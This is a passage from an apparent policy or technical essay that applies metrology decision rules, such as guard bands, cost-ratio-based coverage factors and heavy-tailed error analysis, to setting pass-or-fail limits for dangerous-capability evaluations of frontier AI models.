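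In the 2017 edition, ISO fixed the probability and let the factor vary so that the risk would stay constant. Under the old rule, the risk depended on how wide the tolerance was compared with the uncertainty. Suppose a part has upper and lower limits 4u apart. Guard bands of 2u at each end leave only the midpoint as a passing value, and a part measured there has a 2.3% chance of being too large and a 2.3% chance of being too small, or 4.6% in total. If the limits are far apart, the maximum is 2.3%. An AI threshold usually has only an upper limit, so this problem doesn't arise, but fixing the probability would still help when degrees of freedom differ between evaluations. Unlike a rule that specifies k = 2, it requires a larger k when the evaluator knows u poorly.

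Guard bands also cause good items to fail. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), a guide to checking conformity, says that keeping the risk of false acceptance small means tolerating a large risk that marginally conforming items fail. An item whose true value is one standard uncertainty below the limit passes 16% of the time with a guard band of 2u and less than 2% of the time with one of 3.09u. ISO recommends a two-stage assessment, which can reduce this risk by measuring again if the first stage is inconclusive. The benefit depends on whether the second stage provides new information about the largest source of uncertainty.

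### Which side of the limit the guard band goes on

JCGM's best-known example of a very high confidence level concerns speeding tickets. The speed limit is 100 km/h, and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% of the measured speed. Because a ticket can lead to a court appearance, JCGM asks what reading would make it at least 99.9% probable that the driver exceeded the limit.

The reading v must be 3.09 standard uncertainties above 100, and each standard uncertainty is 0.02v. Therefore

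v − 100 = 3.09 × 0.02v, which gives v = 100/(1 − 0.0618) ≈ 107 km/h.

With k = 2, the answer would be about 104 km/h. The higher level protects drivers who were under the limit, but it lets many speeding drivers escape. Only about a fifth of drivers whose true speed is 105 km/h would get a ticket.

JCGM calls this guarded rejection, because the guard band lies above the limit and protects the accused. A capability threshold needs the guard band below the limit, to protect the people a dangerous model could harm. Being 99.9% sure that a car was within the speed limit would require a reading of no more than about 94 km/h from the same radar. A reading between 94 and 107 km/h doesn't establish, with 99.9% confidence, either that the car was speeding or that it was within the limit.

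ISO's 2017 standard calls this middle range the uncertainty zone. Under the standard, values in the zone count as failures when a supplier is trying to prove that a part conforms, and as passes when a customer is trying to prove that it doesn't. A developer who wants to release a model without extra safeguards is in the supplier's position. If a regulator instead had to prove that the model was over the threshold, the speeding-ticket rule would apply, and a model could go without extra safeguards even when it was almost 99.9% likely to be over.

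The required confidence level also depends on what the result leads to. In another JCGM example, a laboratory screens animals for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that occurs naturally in some of them. The threshold is 2.00 µg/L (micrograms per litre), and the standard deviation, estimated from ten samples, is 0.20 µg/L. With 9 degrees of freedom, the one-sided 95% t-factor is 1.83, so the laboratory treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 µg/L or above. 95% confidence is enough here because a suspect result leads only to a confirmation test.

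Anti-doping laboratories use a similar margin above the threshold, but its width is the same for every laboratory. According to ILAC, the World Anti-Doping Agency calculates the margin by multiplying 1.645 by the largest standard uncertainty it permits. For AI, a fixed margin would remove a developer's incentive to understate u, but also the reward for measuring more precisely. It would also be too small if the true uncertainty exceeded the permitted maximum.

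### The risk for one item and the average over many

The risks so far are specific risks, for one item with a known reading. To calculate the global risk, the average over everything they produce, manufacturers need a distribution g(η) of the true values η that their process generates. For an upper limit, the global risk of false acceptance is approximately

R_C = ∫ g(η) Φ((A − η)/u) dη, taken over all η above T.

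The integral multiplies the frequency of each excessive true value by the chance that an item with that value passes, and adds up the results.

JCGM applies this to a maker of ball bearings. A bearing's radial error motion, its unwanted sideways movement, must be less than 2 µm (micrometres). The bearings average 1 µm with a standard deviation of 0.5 µm, and about 4.2% exceed the limit. The test has a standard uncertainty, u, of 0.25 µm. The maker wants at most 0.1% of bearings to be defective and still pass. A guard band of 1.3u achieves this by setting the acceptance limit at about 1.7 µm, but about 7.5% of all bearings are then good ones that fail.

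A bearing measured right at the acceptance limit has about a 3% chance of exceeding 2 µm, 30 times the global figure, when its reading is combined with JCGM's distribution for the process. The reading alone would give a chance of nearly 10%. The global figure is low because most bearings are far from the limit.

ILAC notes that an instrument can pass under a rule with a 2% global risk of false acceptance even when its own risk is close to 50%. ILAC considers the global figure suitable for customers who actively manage their calibration intervals, because they know how their instruments behave as a group.

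Global risk also changes when the products change, even if the test stays the same. Allard, Fischer and colleagues, in *Risk calculations for conformity assessment in practice*, give the example of waste bags that must be at least 13.3 µm thick. When the manufacturer raises the average thickness from 15 to 17 µm, the global risk of rejecting a good bag falls from 6.7% to 2.5%, because fewer bags are close to the limit.

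Frontier models instead tend to move towards the limit as each generation becomes more capable. There is therefore no stable distribution g(η) to average over, and correct passes by models far below a threshold are weak evidence about the first model to come close. An evaluator should therefore use the specific risk. Earlier models are still useful evidence for calculating it, but a rising trend may mean the new model is more likely to be over the threshold than its test result alone suggests.

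### Bias and the placing of the threshold

JCGM assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for all recognised significant systematic effects. This assumption matters for AI evaluations because a test may give a model weaker tools or fewer attempts than a real attacker would, and so underestimate what the model can do. If the estimate is too low by one standard uncertainty (u) and nobody corrects it, a guard band of 2u protects only as well as one of 1u. The highest risk of false acceptance then rises from 2.3% to 16%. With a guard band of 3.09u, it rises from 0.1% to 1.8%.

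Raising k can offset a bias of this size, but the stated level of confidence then no longer holds. It is better to estimate the bias, correct for it, and include the uncertainty of the correction in u. JCGM's assumption does not cover unrecognised bias, so the percentages don't account for it.

JCGM also treats the tolerance limit as a fixed number. It acknowledges that the limit can be hard to set in areas such as food safety, where the consequences of a wrong decision may be hard to assess, but it keeps that difficulty separate from measurement uncertainty. For AI, a guard band allows for errors in measuring the model, but not for the possibility that the danger starts well below the chosen threshold.

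In its 2022 guide, ISO recommends that limits not include any explicit or implicit allowance for measurement uncertainty. ILAC notes that some test standards do include one, in which case the acceptance limit can equal the tolerance limit. Building the allowance into the limit makes sense when everyone uses the same well-understood method. But the uncertainty of AI evaluations varies widely, so evaluators would find it hard to tell whether a "conservative" threshold already contained enough margin.

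### Who chooses the decision rule

JCGM describes the choice of tolerance and acceptance limits as "business or policy decisions" that depend on the consequences of departing from the intended quality. Its guide shows how to calculate the risk for a given acceptance limit, or the limit for a given risk. Someone else has to decide how much risk is acceptable, by weighing the consequences of wrongly accepting an item against those of wrongly rejecting one.

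ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires the laboratory to agree the decision rule with the customer unless the specification already contains one. ILAC says they should do this before taking any measurements, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. In JCGM's example, a diode's breakdown voltage is 1.4 standard uncertainties inside the limit, so the probability that it conforms is 92%. The diode passes under simple acceptance but fails under a rule that requires at least 95%.

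This guidance is still current. UKAS (2026) reports that Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over ILAC's role on 1 January 2026 and has since reissued the guidelines in a technically equivalent form.

According to ILAC, the recipient of a test result specifies the decision rule and therefore takes the risk of a wrong decision. A company that has its own instruments calibrated bears much of that risk. A developer that commissions an evaluation of its own model bears the consequences of a false rejection, but most of the harm from a false acceptance could fall on other people. If the developer, as the evaluator's customer, chose k, it would be setting a level of protection for people who had no part in the agreement. ILAC already says that laboratories must follow a decision rule prescribed by law, whatever the customer would prefer. A regulator could therefore set the probability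 for a capability threshold without departing from normal accreditation practice.

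## What confidence level does the cost of a wrong decision imply?

Whoever sets the permitted probability of a false acceptance can derive it from the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection. JCGM notes that if the goal is to minimise cost, "a suitable economic model" reduces the design of a pass-or-fail test to direct calculation. For a single upper threshold, the calculation takes a few lines.

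### The expected-loss rule

Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, given everything the evaluator knows. Let C_A be the cost of a false acceptance and C_R the cost of a false rejection, each compared with making the right decision about the same model. Passing the model has an expected loss of pC_A, and failing it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C_R. Passing is therefore better when

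pC_A < (1 − p)C_R.

Dividing by C_R and writing R for the cost ratio C_A/C_R gives

p < 1/(1 + R).

If a false acceptance is 1,000 times as bad as a false rejection, the evaluator should pass the model only if the chance that it is over the threshold is below 1 in 1,001. For a normal distribution, that corresponds to a coverage factor of k ≈ 3.1.

Anyone who adopts a coverage factor also implicitly chooses a value for R, because a permitted probability p implies a cost ratio of (1 − p)/p. For example, a one-sided k = 2 permits a 2.3% risk, which is right when a false acceptance costs about 43 times as much as a false rejection.

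| Rule | Highest permitted risk | Implied R |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 50% | 1 |
| JCGM's resistors | 16% | 5 |
| ISO's 95% default | 5% | 19 |
| JCGM's ball bearings | 3% | 31 |
| k = 2 | 2.3% | 43 |
| k = 3 | 0.135% | 740 |

In another example from JCGM's guide to conformity assessment, a factory makes 1,500 Ω resistors with a tolerance of ±0.2 Ω, and about 10% of them fall outside it. The factory tests each resistor with an ohmmeter that has a standard uncertainty of 0.04 Ω, and accepts those that read within ±0.18 Ω of 1,500 Ω. Out of 100 resistors, 84 pass, including one bad one, and 16 fail, including seven good ones. A resistor measured right at the acceptance limit has about a 16% chance of being out of tolerance, so these limits minimise cost if selling a bad resistor costs about five times as much as scrapping a good one.

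JCGM's speeding-ticket rule implies a much higher ratio, and there the worse error is a false alarm rather than a miss. Requiring 99.9% confidence before issuing a ticket makes sense if fining an innocent driver is 999 times as bad as letting a speeding one go.

### Why k rises so slowly

The table gives the permitted probability and the normal-distribution k for larger cost ratios.

| Cost ratio R | Permitted probability of exceeding the threshold | k |
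|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.1 |
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 4.8 |
| 1 billion | 1 in a billion | 6.0 |

Between the first row and the last, R rises by a factor of 50 million but k rises only by a factor of 3.6. k grows this slowly because the normal distribution's density falls in proportion to exp(−k²/2), so the logarithm of R grows roughly as the square of k. The resulting formula, k ≈ √(2 ln R), gives values that are somewhat too high. For a ratio of 1,000 it gives 3.7 instead of 3.1, and for a billion it gives 6.4 instead of 6.0.

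Each extra standard uncertainty of margin divides the risk by a larger number than the one before it. Going from k = 1 to k = 2 divides the risk by about 7, while going from k = 5 to k = 6 divides it by about 290. With heavier tails than a normal distribution, the same cost ratios require much larger coverage factors.

If the tails are normal, people who disagree widely about how bad a catastrophe would be can still choose similar values of k. Someone who thinks R is 1,000 would choose 3.1, and someone who thinks it is 10,000 would choose 3.7. Whether u is 10 or 15 units makes a bigger difference to the margin.

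### Cost ratios in industry

Metrologists have used expected loss to set measurement requirements since at least the 1990s. In *What exactly is fitness for purpose in analytical measurement?*, Thompson and Fearn (1996) observed that few analysts or users of data could specify exactly what quality of data a task needed, and proposed defining fitness for purpose as minimal expected loss. In *A decision theory approach to fitness for purpose in analytical measurement*, Fearn, Fisher and colleagues (2002) worked out the theory for accepting or rejecting a batch of material, with examples from a production process and a land reclamation site. The theory leaves out systematic errors, which may well be the larger problem in AI evaluations.

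*Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (Phillips and Krystek, 2014), like JCGM, treats the choice of decision rule as a business decision, because the relative size of the two risks depends on the economics of the product.

Hegedűs (2014), in *Risk-Based Consideration of Measurement Uncertainty in Decisions*, calculated how much profit a manufacturer loses by ignoring the costs of wrong decisions. In his simulation, parts must measure at least 100 units, the process averages 105 with a standard deviation of 4, and the measurement uncertainty u is 2. At a cost ratio of 19, profit is highest with a guard band of 1.2u, at 5.7 per part, compared with 4.9 for the standard 2u band and 2.5 for no guard band. At a cost ratio of 9, profit is higher with no guard band (5.5) than with the 2u band (5.0).

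If passing a bad part and rejecting a good one cause equal losses, the best policy is to pass parts that measure as much as 0.6u below the limit. Most parts from this process are good, so a reading slightly below the limit is more likely to come from measurement error than from a bad part. The p in the expected-loss rule includes this background knowledge. For frontier models, the rising trend in capabilities could instead make the acceptance limit stricter.

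Hegedűs also gives the costs for a real product, the plastic housing of a car's fuel pump. If a faulty housing gets through, the supplier has to cut apart the finished assembly to recover the pump. His figures give a cost ratio of about 9. Adjusting the control limits to reflect this ratio cut the cost of process control by 37%, though the saving was less than 1% of the cost of manufacture.

The ratio can be low even for a safety device. In *Modification of Conformance Assessment Techniques Considering Uncertainties and Risks*, Hegedűs describes sensors for a system that keeps a car stable in critical situations. His figures imply an R of only about 7, because later factory tests would catch a faulty sensor before it reached the road, so a false acceptance costs only the wasted work and parts.

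An AI developer could make a similar argument if it monitors a model closely after release and can withdraw it. The argument would fail for a model whose weights the developer has published, because nobody can recall them. R therefore depends on the type of release as well as the capability, and the same evaluation result could justify one type of release but not another.

Some methods use a cost ratio implicitly. *Metrics Related to Confusion Matrix as Tools for Conformity Assessment Decisions* (2023) proposes choosing the guard band for bearing rings with measures from machine learning, such as accuracy, the share of items classified correctly. Maximising accuracy treats both errors as equally bad. This is the expected-loss rule with R = 1, which would be a poor choice for a dangerous capability.

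### The cost of misjudging the ratio

Nobody knows R for a dangerous AI capability to within a factor of 10, and perhaps not to within a factor of 1,000. The consequences of guessing too high and too low are very different, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that models' true capabilities are spread evenly around the threshold and that measurement errors are normal with a known u. The average loss from both kinds of error, in units of C_R, is then proportional to

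u × [kΦ(k) + φ(k) + R(φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k)))],

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(k) is the probability of a value below k. The first two terms come from false rejections, and the term with R comes from false acceptances. The table gives the part in square brackets.

| Evaluator's assumption | k | Loss if R is really 20 | Loss if R is really 1,000 | Loss if R is really 1 million |
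|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 20 | 1.67 | 2.1 | 21 | 20,000 |
| R = 1,000 | 3.09 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 280 |
| R = 1 million | 4.75 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

An evaluator who assumes R is a million when it is actually 20 incurs a little over twice the lowest possible loss, while the reverse mistake incurs about 4,000 times the lowest possible loss. This is a strong reason to choose a high k when R is uncertain.

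The result depends on the size of the guard band relative to the range of models being tested. If u is so large that every useful model fails with a guard band of 4.75u, the loss from false rejections may be far greater than the table shows.

### Repeated assessments

A 2.3% risk may seem small for one decision, but frontier models come out often and evaluators test each one for several dangerous capabilities. Five models tested for four capabilities make twenty assessments. If each has a 2.3% chance of being a false acceptance and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

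1 − (1 − 0.023)²⁰ ≈ 37%.

This is the worst case, with every reading exactly at the acceptance limit. If every reading were one standard uncertainty lower, the total would be about 2.7%. The worst case still matters if developers tune their models or safeguards to pass just under the limit.

To keep the total risk across all twenty assessments at 2.3%, each one would need a risk limit of about 0.115%, or k ≈ 3.05. Keeping the total at 0.1% would require k ≈ 3.9 for each.

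The assessments are unlikely to be independent, since they may share a test suite and a method for getting the best performance out of a model. If their errors were fully shared and every reading were at the acceptance limit, the chance of at least one false acceptance would be only 2.3%, but all twenty acceptances would be false if any were. The expected number of false acceptances is about 0.46 whether the errors are shared or independent. Shared errors are much worse, though, for a harm that a society could survive once but not twenty times.

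Repeated decisions don't by themselves call for a higher k if their losses simply add up, because minimising the expected loss of each decision also minimises the expected total. But if a first catastrophe would destroy much of what later decisions were meant to protect, C_A should include that loss, which makes R higher from the first decision. A government may also set a limit on the probability of catastrophe per decade. It then has to divide that limit among all the expected assessments, including those by other developers.

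Retesting the same model after it fails makes a wrong pass more likely. With k = 2, a model exactly at the threshold has a 2.3% chance of passing a single evaluation. If the developer can run up to twenty independent evaluations and needs only one pass, the chance rises to 37%. A decision rule can prevent this by requiring the evaluator to combine all the results into one estimate.

### Measuring better instead of widening the margin

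Raising k lowers one risk at the expense of the other, but reducing u can lower both.

Suppose the threshold is 100 units and a model's true capability is 60, well within the safe range.

| R | u | k | Acceptance limit | Chance that the safe model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.09 | 69.1 | 18% |
| 1 million | 10 | 4.75 | 52.5 | 77% |
| 1 million | 5 | 4.75 | 76.2 | 0.06% |

With u = 10, most models like this one fail the test when the rule is tightened from a cost ratio of 1,000 to a million. Halving u to 5 under the tighter rule raises the acceptance limit above the original 69.1, even though the permitted risk is a thousand times smaller. A margin of 31 units covers a ratio of 1,000 when u is 10 and about 3 billion when u is 5.

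In JCGM's example of a factory that uses simple acceptance, a better instrument cuts u to a fifth. The share of production that is bad but passes falls from about 0.1% to 0.04%, and the share that is good but fails falls from about 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether the instrument is worth buying depends on its price and the savings from fewer mistakes.

Even small changes in u can matter financially. In *An Economic Model for the Value Attributable to High-Quality Calibrations*, King and Nayak (2023) consider a manufacturer that loses access to the most accurate calibrations, which raises the standard deviation of its measurements by about 3%. The chance of scrapping good output rises from 5% to 5.3%, and the chance of missing bad output from 20% to 21.4%. The cost of mistakes as a share of the value of output rises by 0.8 percentage points. They assume that passing a bad item costs only twice as much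 as scrapping a good one.

Better measurement also costs money, so at some point further improvement isn't worthwhile. *Optimised uncertainty at minimum overall cost…* (Ramsey, Lyn and Wood, 2001) balances the cost of sampling and analysing food against the losses from misclassifying it. *Optimised uncertainty and cost operating characteristics* (Pendrill, 2010) extends the approach to car parts, minimising the cost of testing plus the cost of the customer's risk. For a frontier model, a false rejection could delay a product worth far more than the evaluation, so the optimum is probably at a much smaller u than a developer would reach with a fixed testing budget.

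However, an evaluator can't always make u small enough by running more tests. Suppose u = 10 combines 8 units of random variation between runs with 6 units of uncertainty about whether the test represents real attacks. Four times as many runs would halve the first component but reduce u only to √(4² + 6²) ≈ 7.2. Even unlimited runs would only bring u down to 6, so the evaluator would need a more realistic test to reach 5.

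Using prior information can also reduce u. In *Calculation of Measurement Uncertainty Using Prior Information*, Phillips, Estler and colleagues (1998) found that including what a laboratory already knows about the measurand can cut the expanded uncertainty by up to 85% in typical examples. For a new frontier model, that knowledge would come mostly from earlier models, and it would mislead the evaluator if capability had suddenly jumped.

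### The costs of holding a model back

False rejections also do harm. Patients or researchers may have to wait for a useful model, and a careful developer that delays may lose ground to a less careful one. The expected-loss rule includes these harms in C_R. If they make a false rejection ten times as harmful as first assumed, R falls from 1,000 to 100 and k from 3.1 to 2.3.

Competition can reduce C_A as well. If there is a 90% chance that a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model anyway, stopping this one prevents only a tenth of the expected harm. R then falls by another factor of 10, to 10, and k falls to about 1.3. Someone who accepts both adjustments would want a smaller margin than calibration laboratories use.

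The second adjustment is hard to justify in a rule that applies to everyone. Each developer could cite the others' releases as a reason to lower its standard, and together they would cause the harm that each treated as inevitable. A regulator whose rule binds all the main developers shouldn't make this adjustment. A regulator with authority over only a few of them has to make some allowance for the rest, but it should also consider the chance that its example will make the others more careful.

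The consequences of rejection matter just as much. If a model that fails can still be released, but only with stronger safeguards, it keeps most of its benefits, so C_R is lower and R is higher than if failure meant a permanent ban. The cost of retesting is lower still. Hegedűs cites a 2006 paper by Forbes in which the options are to accept, reject or measure again, and the one with the lowest expected cost is chosen. If retesting is an option, the evaluator can reserve outright rejection for models that a better test couldn't clear.

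### Harm that increases gradually

The rule treats a model just above the threshold as fully dangerous and one just below it as harmless, but real harm probably increases with capability. Some economic models of measurement allow for this. King and Nayak describe one by Usuda and Henson in which losses grow as a product deviates from its target, even within the limits.

The evaluator can replace pC_A with the expected harm over all possible values of the measurand. If harm rises linearly from zero at the threshold to 1,000 times the cost of a false rejection at one standard uncertainty above it, the best k is 2.7. If harm jumps to 1,000 times that cost at the threshold and stays there, the best k is 3.1. If it jumps to that level and then grows tenfold with each further standard uncertainty, the best k is 3.3. For normal errors, then, treating harm as a sudden jump is a tolerable simplification.

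It is less tolerable if substantial harm begins below the threshold, an error that no value of k corrects.

### Counting caution twice

Policymakers may already have set the threshold low to be safe. Suppose serious danger begins at 100 units but they choose a threshold of 80, and the evaluator then applies k = 3.09 with u = 10. The acceptance limit is 49, which is 5.1 standard uncertainties below the level where danger begins. The highest risk of accepting a dangerous model is then about 1 in 5.6 million, as though R were 5.6 million instead of 1,000. Safe models fail because the policymakers and the evaluator independently allowed for the same error.

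Following ISO's advice to keep allowances for measurement uncertainty out of the limit would prevent this. But the gap between 80 and 100 may be there because policymakers don't know exactly where danger begins, or because they expect users to improve a model after its evaluation. A guard band for measurement error covers neither, so removing the gap would leave no allowance for either.

Even then, adding two full margins is too cautious if the uncertainties are independent. Suppose the best estimate of where danger begins is 100 units, and both that estimate and the measurement of the model have a standard uncertainty of 10. Two separate margins of 3.09 × 10 would put the acceptance limit at 38. The combined uncertainty is √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1, so a single margin of 3.09 × 14.1 would put the limit at 56. The evaluator can calculate this only if policymakers publish their best estimate of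 the dangerous level and its uncertainty, rather than only a "conservative" threshold.

### Unlimited losses

If the loss from a false acceptance is infinite, its permitted probability is zero. Under a normal distribution, every reading leaves some probability that the true value is above the threshold, so the rule would forbid every model, however low its measured capability. Hegedűs's method avoids this by requiring a finite number of outcomes, each with a finite monetary value.

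Even very large losses can satisfy that condition. Valuing 8 billion lives at $10 million each gives a loss of $80 quadrillion. If a false rejection costs $1 billion, R is 80 million and k is 5.6. Multiplying the loss by a further million to account for future generations raises k only to 7.6. C_A should be the expected harm from a false acceptance, not the worst imaginable harm. If only one misjudged model in a thousand would kill everyone and the others would do no harm, R falls from 80 million to 80,000 and k falls to 4.2.

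Treating extinction as infinitely bad creates a further problem, because rejecting a model could also lead to extinction, for instance if the model would have helped stop a pandemic. However small that probability, both choices then have infinite expected losses, and the rule can't rank them. We can still compare the choices by assigning extinction a finite loss, or by comparing only the probability of extinction under each choice.

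The economist Martin Weitzman argued that even if each outcome has a finite value, the expected loss can be unbounded when the tails of the distribution are poorly known and ever larger losses remain possible. The factors of 5.6 and 7.6 also assume normal tails.

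## What changes when the tails of the uncertainty are poorly known?

High cost ratios require a permitted risk of 0.1% or less. To find k for so small a risk, an evaluator has to assume a shape for the far tail of the uncertainty, and JCGM warns that such assumptions usually have little evidence to support them. According to Annex G of the GUM, intervals with a level of confidence of 99% or more are "especially difficult" to justify, because people generally know little about the tails of the input distributions. This is true even if nobody has overlooked a systematic effect.

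Some imprecision is harmless at ordinary confidence levels. JCGM sees little sense in distinguishing a 95% interval from a 94% or 96% one, since the chance of missing the true value only changes from 1 in 20 to 1 in 17 or 1 in 25. But if an interval is stated at 99.9% and its true level is 98.9%, the chance of missing the true value is 11 times the stated chance.

The usual reason for assuming a normal distribution is the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent errors of similar size is approximately normal. The approximation is most accurate in the middle of the distribution. JCGM's example is a sum of three errors with equal flat distributions. The correct two-sided factors are 1.94 at 95% and 2.38 at 99%, compared with 1.96 and 2.58 for a normal distribution. At a one-sided level of 99.9%, the correct factor is 2.64, compared with 3.09, and an error of more than 3 standard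 deviations is impossible. The normal factors in this example are therefore larger than necessary, which is the safe direction. If one of the inputs had a heavy tail, the normal factor could be too small, and a good fit in the middle would not reveal the problem.

### The same risk under different assumptions

The table gives the coverage factor for three levels of one-sided risk. The last three rows are worst cases over every distribution that fits the description.

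| Assumption about the error | k for 5% | k for 0.1% | k for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| t, 9 degrees of freedom | 1.8 | 4.3 | 10.7 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 2.1 | 7.2 | 42 |
| t, 2 degrees of freedom | 2.9 | 22 | 707 |
| Symmetric with a single peak, known standard deviation | 2.1 | 15 | 471 |
| Single peak, known standard deviation | 2.8 | 21 | 667 |
| Known standard deviation only | 4.4 | 32 | 1,000 |

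The largest coverage factor is less than three times the smallest at 5%, ten times at 0.1%, and about 200 times at one in a million.

The last row comes from Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of the better-known Chebyshev inequality. Whatever the distribution, the probability that an error exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations is at most

1/(1 + k²).

Setting this bound equal to 0.001 gives k = √999 ≈ 31.6. If the distribution has a single peak, the bound for large k is 4/9 as large, and the required k falls to 21. If the distribution is also symmetric, the bound is 2/(9k²) and the required k is 15.

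Cantelli's bound is exact for one peculiar distribution, in which the error is almost zero with probability 99.9% and 31.6 standard deviations with probability 0.1%. This distribution fairly describes a test that works very well unless it has a hidden fault, though few people would expect the random errors of a voltmeter to follow it.

These bounds hold only if the standard deviation is finite and the evaluator knows it. A t-distribution with 2 degrees of freedom has no finite standard deviation, so its factor of 22 can exceed the "worst case" of 21 for distributions with a single peak. If the evaluator's estimate of the standard deviation is half the true value, the factor in every row must be doubled, so even k = 32 does not guarantee the intended coverage.

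Cantelli's inequality, which assumes nothing about the shape of the tail, is useless in practice. With a threshold of 100 units and u = 10, the acceptance limit is 69 under a normal distribution, 28 under a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, and −216 under Cantelli's inequality. Evaluators using the last limit would reject every model, so they have to assume something about the tail and defend that assumption.

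### How fast k grows with the cost ratio

With normal errors, k grows only as about √(2 ln R), where R is the cost ratio. For a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the probability of exceeding a large k is approximately c/k^ν, where c is a constant that depends on ν. Setting that probability equal to 1/R gives

k ≈ (cR)^(1/ν).

When ν = 4, c is 3, so R = 1,000,000 requires k ≈ (3,000,000)^(1/4) ≈ 42. When ν = 2, c is ½, and the same R requires k ≈ 707. Once R is large, multiplying it by 1,000 multiplies k by about 5.6 when ν = 4 and by about 32 when ν = 2. Under a normal distribution, raising R from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds only about 1.7 to k.

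Under normal tails, a person who puts R at 1,000 would choose a coverage factor of k = 3.1, and a person who puts it at 10,000 would choose 3.7. Under a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, they would choose 7.2 and 13, and with 2 degrees of freedom, 22 and 71. The ratio of 80 million that came from valuing 8 billion lives requires k = 5.6 under normal tails and about 124 with 4 degrees of freedom.

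Widening the margin also reduces the risk by less when the tail is heavier than normal. Going from k = 5 to k = 6 divides the risk by about 290 if the tail is normal, but only by about 2 if it follows a t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom.

Heavy tails weaken the case for choosing a high k when R is uncertain, but they don't reverse it. With 4 degrees of freedom, an evaluator who assumes R is a million when it is really 20 incurs about 13 times the lowest possible loss, compared with a little over twice under normal errors. Assuming R is 20 when it is really a million still leads to about 900 times the lowest possible loss.

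A wrong assumption about the tail can undo a careful estimate of R. If an evaluator uses the normal factor for R = 1,000 but the errors have 4 degrees of freedom, the real risk is 1.8%, which would be right only if R were about 54.

### How heavy the tails of real measurements are

In the t-factor procedure, heavy tails come from having too few readings to know u, and more readings make them thinner. Errors can also have heavy tails that more readings don't remove. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) looked for such tails in about 41,000 published measurements of 3,200 quantities. The medical data came from trials in Cochrane reviews, and the data on particles and on radioactive nuclei came from standard compilations. A fourth group came from comparisons in which many laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or a contaminated food sample, without seeing one another's results.

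Every quantity had at least five measurements that were as independent as Bailey could establish. Bailey compared all possible pairs of measurements of each quantity by calculating

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²),

the difference between the two results in units of their combined standard uncertainty. This requires no knowledge of the true value. If errors were normal and laboratories stated u correctly, z would exceed 2 in 4.6% of pairs and exceed 5 in fewer than one pair in a million.

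The last column below applies Bailey's fitted distributions for individual measurements to a one-sided risk of 0.1%.

| Field | Pairs with z above 2 | Pairs with z above 5 | z that 95% of pairs stay within | Fitted ν for pairs | k for a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 9.0 | 1.6 | about 70 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 | 2.0 | about 20 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 | 2.8 | about 13 |
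| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 | 3.3 | about 11 |
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 1.96 | Infinite | 3.1 |

Bailey tried many kinds of curve, and t-distributions with few degrees of freedom fitted best by far. The factors in the last column are sensitive to small changes in the fit, especially the factor of 70, but they don't extrapolate far beyond the data. In medicine, for instance, 0.3% of pairs differed by more than 10 combined standard uncertainties.

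Even the ordinary coverage factor of 2 gave less than its nominal 95% coverage. Two results differed by no more than two combined standard uncertainties in only 65% of pairs from laboratory comparisons and 82–84% of pairs in the other three fields.

Tails were much thinner for physical standards such as length, mass and voltage, where six leading national laboratories agreed well enough for a fitted ν of about 10. When the same six laboratories measured chemical quantities, such as the mercury in salmon, the tails were heavier, with ν about 2. The kind of measurement evidently matters more than the skill of the laboratory. AI evaluation is probably more like the chemical measurements, because the result depends heavily on how the evaluator prepares the model and the test.

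### Where the heavy tails come from

Bailey rejects several ordinary explanations for the heavy tails. Most of the measurements were based on too many readings for small samples to be the cause. Understating every u by the same proportion would widen the distribution of z without changing its shape. Selective publication couldn't explain the tails either, because producing one false result at five standard deviations from normal errors would require suppressing millions of studies. Old measurements weren't the cause, since the laboratory comparisons had the heaviest tails and 93% of their data were less than 16 years old.

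That leaves mistakes and effects that nobody thought of. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value of Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one. It took eight years to trace the error to a plausible but wrong assumption about one part of the apparatus. Several half-lives measured at NIST disagreed with other laboratories' values because a ring that positioned the samples had been slowly slipping for 35 years.

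Bailey's explanation starts with the way researchers look for such faults. They repeat a measurement under different conditions and investigate if the results disagree by more than u allows. Large faults usually show up, while smaller ones survive. If the frequency of possible faults falls as a power α of their size, and researchers make N independent checks, the errors that remain follow something close to a t-distribution with

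ν ≈ N − 1 + α

degrees of freedom. The low observed values of ν would then mean that N is usually small. Researchers may run dozens of checks, but the checks share people, equipment and theory, so they count as only a few independent ones. The model fits the data, which doesn't prove that it is the right explanation.

If it is right, an evaluator can make the tail thinner by adding checks that could fail for different reasons, such as a second team with its own tasks and methods of drawing out a model's abilities. Twenty more runs of the same test would reduce the random part of u but leave N almost unchanged.

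Heavy tails also limit how much a smaller u helps. In the cost calculations, halving u allowed a far higher cost ratio for the same margin. But as u shrinks, previously negligible faults become large relative to it, so ν may stay the same or fall. Bailey expects measurements at the frontier of a science to have heavier tails, because every change to a method can introduce new errors.

The data could understate or overstate the tails. Laboratories that share a bias agree with one another while all being wrong, so disagreement between them sets only a lower bound on the tails. But some of the disagreement isn't measurement error. Medical trials enrol different patients and define outcomes differently, so they don't all measure exactly the same thing. Some errors were gross enough for a second reader to catch. One laboratory reported the radioactivity of a water sample as 139,352 ± 0.82 becquerels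 per kilogram when the true value was about 31. An earlier study of particle physics that left out the 20% of data contributing most to the disagreement found thinner tails than Bailey did.

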